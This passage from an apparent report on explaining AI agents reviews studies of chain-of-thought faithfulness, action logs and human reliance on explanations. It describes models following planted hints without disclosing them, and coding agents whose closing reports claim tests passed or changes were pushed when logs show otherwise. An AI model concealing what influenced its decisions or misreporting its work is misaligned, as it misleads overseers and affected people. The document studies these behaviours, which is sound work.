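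- The action record is a log of the agent's tool calls and their results. The software around the model writes it automatically, so the model has no say in the wording.

Leading developers now show users summaries of their models' reasoning traces. According to Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the raw traces for proprietary reasons, although they charge for them. DeepSeek R1 shows its full trace, which often runs to pages even for a simple problem. Some agent products, such as ChatGPT's agent mode, also show the agent's actions.

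If the phone company rents its model from one of those three firms, it will probably see only a summary of the trace behind a refusal, never the raw trace. The summary may be misleading because the trace itself misdescribes the decision, or because the summary leaves out the part of the trace that mattered.

### Testing a stated reason

Very few operators can trace a decision through the billions of numbers inside a model. Most tests of faithfulness therefore add a known influence to the input and check whether the stated reasons mention it.

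The phone company could, for example, take 1,000 past applications that the agent accepted, add the line "Sales manager: I'd refuse this one" to each file, and run them all again. If the agent now refused 120, and a reader found the manager's remark given as a reason in 48 of those traces, the faithfulness rate would be 48/120, or 40%. The other 72 traces would contain other reasons, such as a short time at the current address, which was already in the file when the agent accepted the same person.

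A language model's output varies from run to run, so some of these decisions would have changed anyway. If the company reruns the original files and the agent refuses 20 of them, the remark caused only about 100 of the 120 refusals. Assuming all 48 mentions are among those 100, the corrected rate is 48%.

The test covers only influences that someone thought to plant, and only cases where the influence reversed the decision. Someone also has to decide what counts as a mention, since a trace might quote the manager but give other grounds for the refusal.

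### What the tests have found

The method goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they arranged the worked examples so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern, or they attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their written reasoning never mentioned these features.

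In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before they answer. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is a poor sign of completeness. When training led models to exploit hints more often, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

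Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and 69.7% of the traces for those answers acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. Young scored the traces with a language model that judged whether each one relied on the hint, and separately with a program that searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

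| Hint | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes it is B" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion ranks as the second-worst hint by one method and the best by the other. The most likely explanation is that nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but only about half clearly relied on the professor's view. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without its scoring rule. DeepSeek R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% with Young's single judge. Young attributes the difference to the wording of the hints, possible updates to the model and the judge's broader criteria.

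The newest models still follow incorrect hints at least some of the time. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication by an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found this in all thirty models it tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had stated in documents accompanying its recent models that they had largely stopped following hints, which would have made the test useless. The GPT-5.6 models followed hints relatively often and rarely mentioned doing so, but the judge could read only summaries of their traces, which may partly explain the low rate of mentions. The choice of judge affected the results here too, as Claude 3 Opus found much less faithfulness than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same transcripts.

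In all thirty models, traces disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after excluding questions that a model sometimes got right without help. When a hint points to the right answer, the model can often find a proper argument for that answer too, and the trace may contain only that argument. This is worrying for the phone company, because if the manager's remark tips the agent towards a refusal that the credit file could also justify, the trace will probably cite the credit file.

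Visible answers leave out even more than traces do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classified 10,506 answers that hints had changed. In 55.4% of them, the trace mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. Young found that GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. These counts are approximate because they rely on keywords, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. An operator that passes on only the final answer discards the trace, where an improper influence is most likely to show up.

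### When the influence comes through a tool

In most of these tests the hint is in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from files, emails and databases that they open with tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the hint's location matters. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with a clue to the user's own preferences. The clue appeared, in identical wording, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some clues summarized the preference plainly, while others were raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

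Gema and colleagues then measured how often the traces for answers that matched the user's preference recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For every model, this rate was lower when the clue came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The rate was also lower for every model when it had to infer the preference from raw material.

Prompting models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably narrow the gap in undisclosed tailoring between the two routes. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because disclosure got worse for clues in the user's message.

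This hint test is the closest to the phone agent's work, since the agent learns almost everything about an applicant from the credit bureau and the company's own records. It is still quite different from a long task, because the researchers wrote the single tool call themselves and the model only continued from its result.

### Do the words have to mean anything?

Beyond the criticism that traces omit things, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a trace can help the model without meaning anything to a human reader. During training, developers typically reward a model for reaching correct answers, whatever it writes on the way. Phrases such as "wait" and "aha" resemble human deliberation because the model learned from human text. Kambhampati and colleagues want people to check the answer itself instead of treating the trace as evidence that it is sound.

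Their strongest evidence comes from mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes with their solutions. Some models also learned from a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored each maze. Others received the same records shuffled, so that each maze came with the search record of a different one. On new mazes of the same kind, the results were as follows:

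| Training | Mazes solved | Correct solutions with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – |
| Solutions and correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Solutions and shuffled traces | 83.3% | 0% |

The models needed to write something before the solution, but it did not have to be about the maze they were solving. Further training that rewarded only correct solutions did not reliably make the traces valid either. In one model, this training raised the share of mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

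These models had never learned a human language, so the experiment proves that useful traces can be meaningless, but not how often a commercial agent's traces are. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a related result from large models. Meaningless filler text before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. The model evidently did some useful computation while processing the filler, and none of it appeared in the text.

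Many researchers still treat chain-of-thought traces as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) surveyed papers that use chain of thought and found that about a quarter presented it as a way to make models interpretable. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 out of 27 did.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint tests, arguing that any account in words must compress a computation spread across a whole network, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. The general point is fair, but it is less persuasive against hint tests because they count only cases where the hint appears to have changed the answer. Leaving a minor factor out of a letter only makes the letter incomplete, but if the sales manager's remark caused the refusal, leaving it out misleads the applicant about the one thing they would want to challenge.

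### When the model has to write out the steps

A better defence of traces is that the hints in these tests are too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is B" without writing anything down. In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which describes a test with harder hints. The questions were mathematics problems that the models could not solve on their own. One hint was a software change note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. To use it, a model had to work out that the sentence has 54 characters, which makes the answer 4,056.

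METR collected 21,272 runs in which the models could not use the clue without writing out steps. A model plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue in only three of them. A second model, which saw the reasoning trace but not the clue, caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the clues were easy enough for the models to use without writing anything, even though the traces often did not acknowledge them.

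The standard was deliberately generous. A trace passed if it showed every major step, even if it gave a false source for them. For example, a trace that attributes the sum to a dream, one of METR's made-up illustrations, would pass. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues. Under a stricter standard, which required the trace to acknowledge the clue, METR found that models were unreliable even on complex clues. Traces that meet the generous standard are good enough for an auditor looking for misconduct, but an applicant would have grounds to complain about one that gave a false source, such as the dream.

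Later work also finds that difficulty matters. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models and found that they often followed simple hints without disclosing them. When a hint needed computation, however, the models followed it at close to the baseline rate. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, instead edited the models' written reasoning. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted an error in one written step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the damaged step had not determined that answer.

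With Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, the planted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of error differed between the tests, which makes the rates harder to compare. But when Jia and Mu planted only numerical errors, the rate was still 16 times as high on difficult multi-step arithmetic as on school mathematics. The pattern was weaker in a model trained for reasoning, where fewer planted errors led to wrong answers.

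Similar tests show that the text of an agent's reasoning can control what the agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two models as agents managing files, some of which were locked. Neither model was seen to move a locked file when it used its own reasoning. The researchers then replaced that reasoning with text written for an otherwise identical case in which the file was unlocked. One model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, and the other in 41 of 104. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that edits to the reasoning strongly redirected an agent's choices in a simple grid world. The agent's preferences also settled well before the trace ended, so the last part of a trace may have little effect on the choice.

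*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that the agents it studied carried out the decisions they stated, but often drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. The measured mismatch between stated decisions and actions varied about tenfold, depending on whether a program inferred the decision from free text or read it from an explicit label. An operator that wants to audit its agent should therefore require the agent to label its decisions.

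These results are compatible with the hint tests. Swapping or damaging a trace tests whether it affects the action, while a hint test checks whether the trace mentions what influenced its content. For example, the manager's remark might make the phone agent dwell on the applicant's short time at their address, and those sentences might then lead to the refusal. Every sentence in the trace would have contributed to the decision, but none would mention the remark.

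Both camps can therefore be right about different decisions. Traces are most dependable when the model needs them to reach an answer, as in a long calculation or a plan with many dependent steps. Deciding to refuse a phone contract is probably easier, and a model can be influenced by one line from a manager, or by a postcode, without writing anything down. An applicant would want to know about this kind of influence. Traces can also persuade people to accept wrong answers, which makes an omission harder to notice.

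### What a record of actions can prove

The action record avoids some of these problems because the model doesn't write it. For the refused applicant, it might show that the agent requested a credit file at 10:02, received one with a missed payment, opened the customer notes and issued a refusal at 10:03. If the software captured every call, the record shows what the agent did, with which data and in what order.

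An agent's log is the best check on what the agent reports about itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the closing reports of coding agents with their logs in 5,851 sessions with real developers. In a typical session, the agent took 59 actions and made four claims about them. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. A report doesn't need to list every action, but some of the claims had no basis in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository when it had only checked their status.

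The two researchers checked 99 of the less straightforward claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. A language model that checked the same claims accepted 66, so operators should be careful about automating this check. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its closing report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. A reader who relies on the report can therefore easily miss a change of course.

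A log can rule out some stated reasons. If the company's letter blames a failed employment check and the log contains no such check, the letter is wrong. But the log can't show which of the available facts the agent acted on. The phone agent had both the missed payment and the manager's remark available when it refused, and the log would look the same whichever one led to the refusal. This is a serious gap wherever a legal question depends on how the operator actually reached its decision.

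*From Evidence to Action* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its study of agents that use tools to take consequential actions. The logs showed whether an agent had gathered evidence that supported its action, but not whether it relied on that evidence. There is reason to doubt that it did, since agents sometimes went ahead even when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence. Agents reacted more to a contradictory claim from the requester than to missing evidence.

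Splitting the work among several agents adds another uncertainty. If three sub-agents all recommend refusal, the log records three votes, but *Less Interaction But More Explanation* warns that they may agree because they share assumptions. It recommends telling users whether the sub-agents worked independently and how the system settles disagreements.

The company has to experiment to find out whether the remark caused the refusal. It can restore the inputs from the log and run the application many times with the remark and many times without it, because the output varies. If the agent refuses in 90 of 100 runs with the remark and 20 of 100 without it, the remark made a large difference, whatever the trace contains. This works only if the company saved the complete inputs and can still run the same version of the model.

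## Do explanations help people understand what an agent does?

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it improves a person's mental model of the agent, the picture they use to predict what it will do. This model doesn't have to be complete. A driver can have a good model of a car's brakes without knowing any hydraulics, as long as they expect a longer stopping distance in the rain.

People can also have a wrong mental model without noticing. Suppose the call-centre worker believes that the phone agent refuses everyone with a missed payment. Under the scoring formula, this belief holds for most applicants, so the worker could keep believing it for months. But an applicant with one missed payment, one year at their address and an income of €5,000 a month scores 51 and gets a contract.

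People make similar mistakes with computer-use agents, which operate a web browser for their users. Many participants in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) lost track of whether the agent was running, had stopped or was waiting for them. One saw a text version of the web page, meant for software such as screen readers, took it for the agent's reasoning, and then wrongly described what the agent had done.

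### Testing people and asking them

There are four common ways to test whether someone understands an agent:

- **Predicting the next action.** The worker sees a new application and predicts what the agent will do. The score needs a baseline, because if the agent refuses nine applicants in ten, someone who always answers "refuse" will be right 90% of the time.
- **Predicting the action in a changed situation.** Would the agent accept the refused applicant if they earned €3,000 a month? The score would be 41, so it would still refuse. To get this right for the right reason, the worker needs to know roughly how much income counts.
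- **Finding a fault.** The worker sees a run that went wrong and has to locate the cause. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial of this kind, in which 70 people had to work out which features of an agent's surroundings had led it to an unwanted action.
- **Choosing the better of two agents.** This is close to what an operator does when it buys one. But a person can choose correctly from results alone, without knowing how either agent decides.

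Researchers can also ask participants about a run that has already finished. In *AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a debugging tool for coding agents, participants had to answer 14 questions about the log of one agent's run.

Asking people whether they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the model works" is much easier than testing their understanding, but it measures perceived understanding. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings show only users' opinions, not whether an explanation helps with a given problem. They want more tests based on what people do, such as debugging an agent or working alongside it.

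### Experiments with game-playing agents

Games suit these tests because a researcher can train several agents to play the same game differently and knows what each agent learned to pursue. In 2018, Amir and Amir found that people judged the abilities of Pacman agents better from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from simpler selections of clips. In 2019, Anderson and colleagues tested 124 people on a strategy game. Participants saw bars showing each part of the agent's expected reward, saliency maps, both or neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

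In a 2020 study by Madumal and colleagues, 120 people watched agents play StarCraft II. People who received explanations based on a causal model of the game predicted the agent's behaviour better than people who received two other kinds of explanation. When Septon and colleagues combined reward decomposition with HIGHLIGHTS clips, the decomposition was generally more useful for working out an agent's priorities, although adding the clips helped when the agents' priorities differed only slightly.

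In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could use explanations to identify an agent's goal. They chose this test because earlier work mostly asked people to predict the agent's next action, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent learns to maximise its reward over a whole game. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as fast as possible. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

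| What participants saw | Goals identified correctly |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent's play from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
| A forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, in words and a chart | 34.9% |
| A description of its next action in words | 28.7% |
| A saliency map of what influenced its next action | 22.5% |

With the videos, 44 people got at least three of the four questions right, compared with about five expected from guessing. The reward forecasts did less well than their average suggests, because they were close to useless for three of the four agents. They worked for the agent whose goal was to die (50.5%) because it was the only one with negative rewards. With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues think this happens when the features people consider important for a goal differ from those the network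 uses.

The test favours explanations that cover the future. An agent might move left to pursue any of the four goals, so a description of that move was unlikely to do well. The study also had no group without an explanation, and the video partly just lets participants watch the agent play. The result still counts against saliency maps for this purpose, because participants who saw them did no better than guessing.

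After each kind of explanation, participants rated how easy it had been to identify the goals and how well they understood the explanation. Neither rating correlated with their accuracy. With the descriptions of the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose. In the earlier comparison of written policy summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos, participants' opinions also did not match their accuracy.

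### Finding errors in a browsing agent's work

Tests on language-model agents are rarer and smaller. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent, with 12 people in each. They tested whether people could find mistakes using what the agent displays, which is its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

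In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. The easiest task, adding a pizza to an online basket, went wrong in one of nine attempts. The hardest was working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the agent logged that three items had gone into the basket. The participant read the log and believed it, but the basket held only two items.

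Participants in the second study checked an agent's finished work using one of three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary of what the task required. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they often justified it by citing the agent's "reasonable" process. Any process explanation has this weakness, because a sensible plan can still go wrong in a single step. But participants felt lost when a display left the process out.

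The third study used the lessons of the first two to design a new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 of a standard deviation, but accuracy improved by only 0.18, which with 12 people could easily be chance. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old display (a difference of 0.85). An operator's staff would therefore spend less time reviewing the agent's refusals with this display, but the mistakes they missed would be harder to correct.

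### Who caused the collision?

Contrastive explanations have strong support in theory because people tend to ask why one thing happened instead of another. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, tested them on 101 people in the UK. Participants imagined themselves as passengers in a self-driving car and viewed picture sequences of 24 traffic scenes, including near misses and collisions. Each of four groups read a different kind of caption that Omeiza wrote from a template. Everyone then took a 30-question quiz on scenes without captions and rated the explanations. Guessing on the quiz would give 7.5 points.

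| Caption | Content | Mean quiz score (of 30) | Mean rating (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What" | The car's action, without reasons | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| "What if" | The outcome of a different action | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| "Why" | The reasons for the action | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| "Why not" | The reasons for not doing something else | 20.2 | 3.34 |

In a summary of this research, Winikoff reports that contrastive explanations made no significant difference to understanding compared with plain "why" explanations, but that people who received them were significantly better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss. The results in the thesis are somewhat more favorable to contrastive explanations. On the whole quiz, the "why not" group significantly outscored the "what" and "what if" groups, but its lead of 2.4 points over the "why" group was not reported as significant. It beat all three other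 groups on the ten questions about who had broken a road rule and on the ten about what the car would do next. Predicting an action is a standard test of understanding, so contrastive explanations did help with one part of it.

The templates complicate the comparison because they sometimes called for different content. For near misses and collisions, the "why not" captions had to state the relevant road rule emphatically, while the "why" captions only mentioned that someone had broken it. Reading the rule helps people identify who was at fault. But this can't fully explain the "why not" group's advantage, because that group also did significantly better in scenes with emergency vehicles, where both templates called for the same content.

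For some people, being able to assign responsibility matters more than being able to predict what the agent will do. An applicant who was refused because of a stranger's credit file may never deal with the agent again, but needs to know whether the credit bureau or the phone company made the mistake.

As with Ms. Pacman, participants' opinions of the explanations did not match their scores. They rated the plain "why" captions highest, but the "why not" group learned most. Across all participants, the correlation between ratings and scores was weak and just short of statistical significance.

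### The feeling of having understood

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether adding commentary written by a language model to technical explanations helps people. In the study, 128 people each saw seven visual explanations of predictive models, such as a SHAP chart and a heat map of a faulty circuit board, both with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose in all seven cases, and most among people who had seldom used explanation tools.

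Truss and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points, and each extra point of perceived understanding went with 0.682 points of extra trust:

0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.239

The total rise in trust was 0.255, so only 0.016 was left over. The text may have increased people's trust by helping them understand more, but these figures don't prove it.

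The analysis can't support that conclusion, because its intermediate variable is the participants' rating of their own understanding, and nobody tested what they understood. The link between that rating and trust is also only a correlation between two answers that the same person gave about the same page. If a fluent text leaves a better impression, both answers go up together and the analysis gives the same result. Truss and colleagues accept this, and write that the result fits an illusion of understanding as well as it fits real understanding.

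Some of the texts gave people a separate reason for trust. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and the text about the circuit board mentioned that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This improvement is a reason to trust the tool, but it doesn't explain how the model judged this board. Of the seven cases, the circuit board had the largest rise in perceived understanding.

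*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who received explanations of an AI system felt that they understood it, but were bad at predicting its decisions in new cases. This is an example of what Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overrate their grasp of how things work. In their research, which the paper also recounts, participants felt that they knew how everyday objects such as zips and bicycles work until they had to explain the mechanism in detail.

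Explanations can strengthen the illusion of understanding because a sentence is much easier to follow than to use. The call-centre worker may read that a missed payment took 12 points off the applicant's score, and find this clear. A second missed payment would matter for someone who earns €6,000 a month and has lived at the same address for a year, because the score would fall from 56 to 41. The worker can't work this out from the sentence about the 12 points, and may not realise that until someone asks. Asking staff to write down how the agent reaches a decision before they rate their own understanding would be an easy precaution.

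### When explanations improve measured understanding

In these experiments, explanations generally helped people with a task when they contained the information the task required. Videos of an agent's play helped people identify its goal, and captions about road rules helped them identify who had broken one. Yet developers often choose an explanation method before anyone has decided what it should help people do.

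A contrastive explanation must also compare the agent's action with an alternative the reader had in mind. Winikoff tested contrastive and full explanations of a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone on 104 people, some of whom got no explanation. Contrastive explanations led to higher perceived understanding than full ones in one of six scenarios, which would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. In another scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation addressed why it had not tossed the pancake instead, and so left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped. Winikoff suspects that few participants had considered tossing it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues chose the alternative by anticipating the mistake a person was likely to make,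 and found that this could improve people's own decisions.

Studies that compare different kinds of decisions mostly use people's ratings of explanations. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) asked people about loans, diagnoses, self-driving cars and film recommendations, and found that contrastive explanations were not the most understandable in general. Preferences varied with the person and the decision. In a loan task described in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on the applicant's features. Counterfactuals may still suit the refused phone applicant, who mainly needs to know what to change.

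Expertise in the task probably helps more than expertise in AI, though there is little direct evidence. Truss and colleagues cite an earlier study in which heat maps raised factory inspectors' detection of defects from 82.0% to 93.0%. Saliency maps, which are similar, didn't help the Ms. Pacman participants. An inspector can check whether a highlighted connector is loose, but a highlighted ghost might be one the agent is chasing or one it is running from. Detecting more defects also doesn't prove that the inspectors understood the model any better. Prior knowledge of AI or of the game did little to predict which Ms. Pacman participants would do well.

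The evidence on the length of explanations concerns effort more than comprehension. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a 2018 experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations with more concepts to keep in mind made people slower and less satisfied. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people who supervised a ship's collision-avoidance system felt that contrastive explanations helped them understand it, but also reported a higher workload. Magentic-UI's users complained that its displays were long and repetitive. Shorter explanations take less effort to read, but the pancake example suggests that whether they improve understanding depends on what is cut.

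Letting people question an agent may not help them understand it much. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 83 people six driving videos, some with crashes, and told them that the car was driving itself. One group got no explanation, one read a written explanation of each scene, one could question a chatbot that played the car, and one got both the text and the chatbot. Median scores on a quiz about the scenes were 57 with no explanation, 58 with the chatbot alone, and 65 in both groups that had the text. Adding the chatbot to the text did not raise scores significantly.

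The text contained many of the facts that the quiz asked about, so people who read it did better partly because they remembered what they had read. The quiz also couldn't test whether people understood an agent, because the videos came from a study of human drivers. The chatbot's failure is still informative, because it had the same facts and answered questions about the scenes with 95% accuracy, but people often didn't ask for them. Only 42% of the questions from the group with the chatbot alone were about what had happened in the scene. Many of the rest were about self-driving cars in general, and the chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-3, answered only about 61% of those correctly.

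## Do explanations help people trust the right decisions?

Explanations can make people overestimate how well they understand an agent, and people who do may also trust it more. Whether that is good depends on whether the agent is right. To calibrate trust, an explanation has to make the call-centre worker more likely to uphold correct refusals and less likely to uphold wrong ones.

### Measuring trust and reliance

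Trust and reliance can come apart. A worker who distrusts the agent may still pass on every refusal because eight callers are waiting, and one who trusts it may still check a case that looks odd. Researchers sort reliance by whether the advice was right:

| | The agent is right | The agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts its decision | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person rejects its decision | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

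Suppose a worker reviews 100 refusals, of which 80 are sound and 20 are faulty. Without explanations, the worker upholds 60 of the sound ones and 10 of the faulty ones. After the company adds explanations, the worker's trust rating rises, and the worker upholds 76 sound refusals and 18 faulty ones. Under-reliance has fallen from 25% to 5%, but over-reliance has risen from 50% to 90%. The trust rating could also have risen if the worker had upheld 76 sound refusals and only two faulty ones.

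Counting correct decisions doesn't solve the problem either. With explanations, the worker made 78 correct decisions instead of 70, but became much worse at telling faulty refusals from sound ones. A worker who upheld everything without reading it would get 80 right. When an agent is usually right, anything that makes people more compliant will improve their accuracy.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings don't show whether reliance is appropriate.

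Acceptance is ambiguous as well, because a person may accept advice that matches what they already thought. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises earlier research for not comparing reliance with the decisions people make when no AI has influenced them. The usual remedy is to ask for a decision first, then show the advice and let the person change their mind. Two ratios follow from this:

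- relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right;
- relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Twenty of the 22 experiments used some version of this two-step procedure. It suits a doctor who wants a second opinion better than the phone company, whose agent refuses the applicant before any worker looks at the case. The worker forms no independent first judgement, and the refusal stands unless they intervene.

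### What happens on average

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. That accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust, though the paper calls the correlation moderate. Results differed between studies by much more than chance would produce. The correlation doesn't measure whether the systems deserved the trust.

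The best recent estimate of how explanations affect decisions comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which pooled 33 studies that recorded whether people's answers in sorting tasks were correct. People who got an AI's advice and an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 of a standard deviation, which puts the typical person with help ahead of about 70% of those without it. Nearly all of that benefit seems to come from the advice. Adding an explanation to the advice improved performance by only 0.09 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), which puts the typical person with an explanation ahead of about 54% of those who got the advice alone.

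Even this may be too generous. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting, and the benefit of explanations rose with the risk:

| Risk of bias | Benefit of adding an explanation to the advice |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The pooled studies covered feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases, so the estimate may not apply to the free-text explanations that language models write.

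An average close to zero could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations have two effects that cancel out. If an agent is right half the time and its explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, people accept as many additional wrong answers as right ones, so their accuracy doesn't change. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

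### Hard science problems with half the answers wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati designed their 2026 study to separate these effects for text written by language models. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, and each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones.

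Participants had to judge whether each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of their basic pay of three dollars. There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, and the others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc case for the answer, or a post-hoc case for and against it. The researchers' main measure was:

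false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

The results were as follows, in per cent:

| What participants saw | Answers judged correct | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3 | 47.3 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Case for the answer | 66.0 | 43.9 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Full reasoning trace | 64.5 | 41.9 | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
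| Summary of the trace | 58.5 | 43.6 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Case for and against | 57.3 | 40.9 | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Because half the answers were wrong, the share judged correct is the average of the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. With the case for the answer, for example, that share is 66.0%, halfway between 74.0% and 58.0%.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only explanations giving the case for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results support only part of this. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, and explanations giving both sides produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers and the lowest false trust.

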